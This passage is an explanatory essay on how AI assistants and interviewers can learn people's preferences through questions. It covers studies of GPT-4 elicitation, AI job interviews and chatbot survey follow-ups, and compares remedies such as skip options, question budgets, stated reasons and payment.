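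Belinda Li and colleagues tested an early version of this in 2023. They used the language model GPT-4 to question people about which articles they would like to read, when it might be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some versions used open questions, while others used yes-or-no questions or borderline cases that GPT-4 generated. The model then predicted how the same people would judge new cases. People's answers were often more informative than instructions they wrote on their own or examples they labelled, and they reported that answering the questions took less effort.

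People who write their own instructions have the most control, but they have to think of everything that matters. The model's questions raised considerations people hadn't anticipated, much as Simon's questions drew attention to combinations his teachers had forgotten. In both experiments, people did better when they were asked some questions than when they were asked none.

In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported a much larger field experiment with AI interviewers. They randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI-led interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring and led to 12% more job offers, although the recruiters had forecast worse results. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, which was also the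 more informative format. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, so an employer who compared the two formats without random assignment would be comparing different groups of applicants.

Job applicants have a strong reason to answer fully. In an ordinary survey, the benefits are more mixed. When Soubhik Barari and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot ask follow-up questions in a web survey of 1,800 people, the answers became more detailed and informative, but respondents had a slightly worse experience. Repeated follow-up questions demand more effort, even if people can answer however they like.

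In the same experiment, the chatbot sorted people's answers into categories during the survey and checked its interpretation with them. It did this moderately well, but it assigned some categories too often, partly because people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. This tendency limits how much asking for confirmation helps. Suppose the writing assistant interprets 80 out of 100 remarks correctly and shows the user each rule before storing it. If she rejects 12 of the 20 wrong rules, 80 of the 88 that remain are right, or 91%. If she approves everything to get back to work, all 20 wrong rules are stored with her approval and the share stays at 80%.

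Offering her two interpretations might work better than asking her to approve one, because she can't answer "Did you mean the greeting or the whole email?" with a polite yes. The question is a pairwise comparison, but it is short and about her own remark, so she doesn't need to read two drafts.

Misreading a remark can do more damage than misreading a click, because the assistant turns the remark into a rule that applies to many later drafts. If she writes "too cheerful" about a letter of condolence and the assistant concludes that she dislikes cheerfulness, it will spoil her birthday greetings too. But she can find a written rule in a list and delete it, which she can't do with the effect of one click on a reward model.

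A system can also learn from free-text corrections without an interview. In 2025, Chuanyang Jin and colleagues took real chatbot conversations in which users had asked for changes, rewrote the answers as requested, and trained models on the results. These models followed instructions and adapted to individual users better than comparison models did. But this method captures only the faults that users mention.

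### What each remedy costs the learner

A designer can keep an informative format and make it more tolerable in several ways. Experiments with learning systems give some support for asking permission, limiting the number of questions and giving reasons, though the evidence for each comes from a few dozen people at most. The evidence for paying people is much stronger and comes mainly from surveys. The evidence for a skip button is mostly indirect, and the evidence for offering alternative formats is mixed.

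| Remedy | What the learner loses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to ask | Questions that people forget to invite | Simon learned nearly as much, and most people preferred this to the conditional mode |
| Skip option | Careful answers from people who would rather not give them | Simon's teachers mostly skipped useless questions |
| Question budget | The last answers, which usually teach least | BusyBody learned about as well from 78% fewer questions |
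| Default format with alternatives | Some information per answer, and answers that are easy to compare | No clear gain in recent mail and web surveys; worse models from the mixed film sign-up |
| Stated reason | A few seconds, and sometimes a view of the whole trade-off | A robot that explained its questions learned more, and people found them easier |
| Payment | Money | Raises survey response, but doesn't make an unpleasant format pleasant |

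A skip option loses information only if the people who use it would otherwise have answered with care. In the earlier example, the button nearly doubled the information because all 40 reluctant users clicked at random without it. If half of them would have answered as carefully as everyone else, the system gets about 32 bits either way. The button loses information only if that share is more than half. Simon's teachers could always refuse its questions. In the every-turn mode they refused a fifth of them, and all 24 taught the exact rule. But nobody tested a version of the robot that required an answer, so the experiment can't show how much learning was lost by letting teachers refuse.

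How much a limit on questions reduces learning depends on how many things the system has to learn. Suppose an assistant wants to know only whether its user prefers short drafts, and she answers in line with her taste nine times in ten. Four comparisons should yield 0.92 bits and two should yield 0.74, so halving the number of questions loses a fifth of the information. If the assistant has four unrelated preferences to learn and asks about each one once, halving the number loses half the information. A system that knows its limit in advance can choose its questions accordingly. *Active Learning within Constrained Environments through* (2019) makes this point about robots, whose teachers may have limited time or attention.

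Letting people switch from the default format need not reduce what the assistant learns, because they may answer more requests in a format they prefer. In the earlier example, a comparison gives 0.53 bits per answer and a thumbs rating 0.3. If some users dislike comparisons so much that they answer only half of them, each request yields about 0.27 bits on average. If the same users would answer 90% of requests for a thumbs rating, each of those also yields about 0.27 bits, in a fifth of the time. The assistant loses nothing by letting these users switch. It does lose information if people who would have answered the comparisons also switch just because the thumbs are there, and it has to learn how reliable each person is in each format. People's needs may also change with the quality of the drafts. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) starts from the observation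 that people adapt their teaching to how well a robot performs, so a text box may be most welcome right after a bad draft.

Giving users a reason is the easiest remedy, but the reason has to be as specific as the explanations that Merker and colleagues tested. A false or vague reason, such as "to improve your experience", wouldn't help because it doesn't tell users what to look for.

Payment takes no information away from the learner, but it changes who answers and why. In a 2013 review, Eleanor Singer and Cong Ye found that incentives reliably raise survey response, cash works better than gifts, and money sent with the request works better than money promised for later. Money doesn't persuade everyone, as the Gulf War veterans who stayed with paper showed. Someone who answers only for the money also has a reason to answer quickly, so an operator that pays per comparison needs a way to check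 that people read both drafts.
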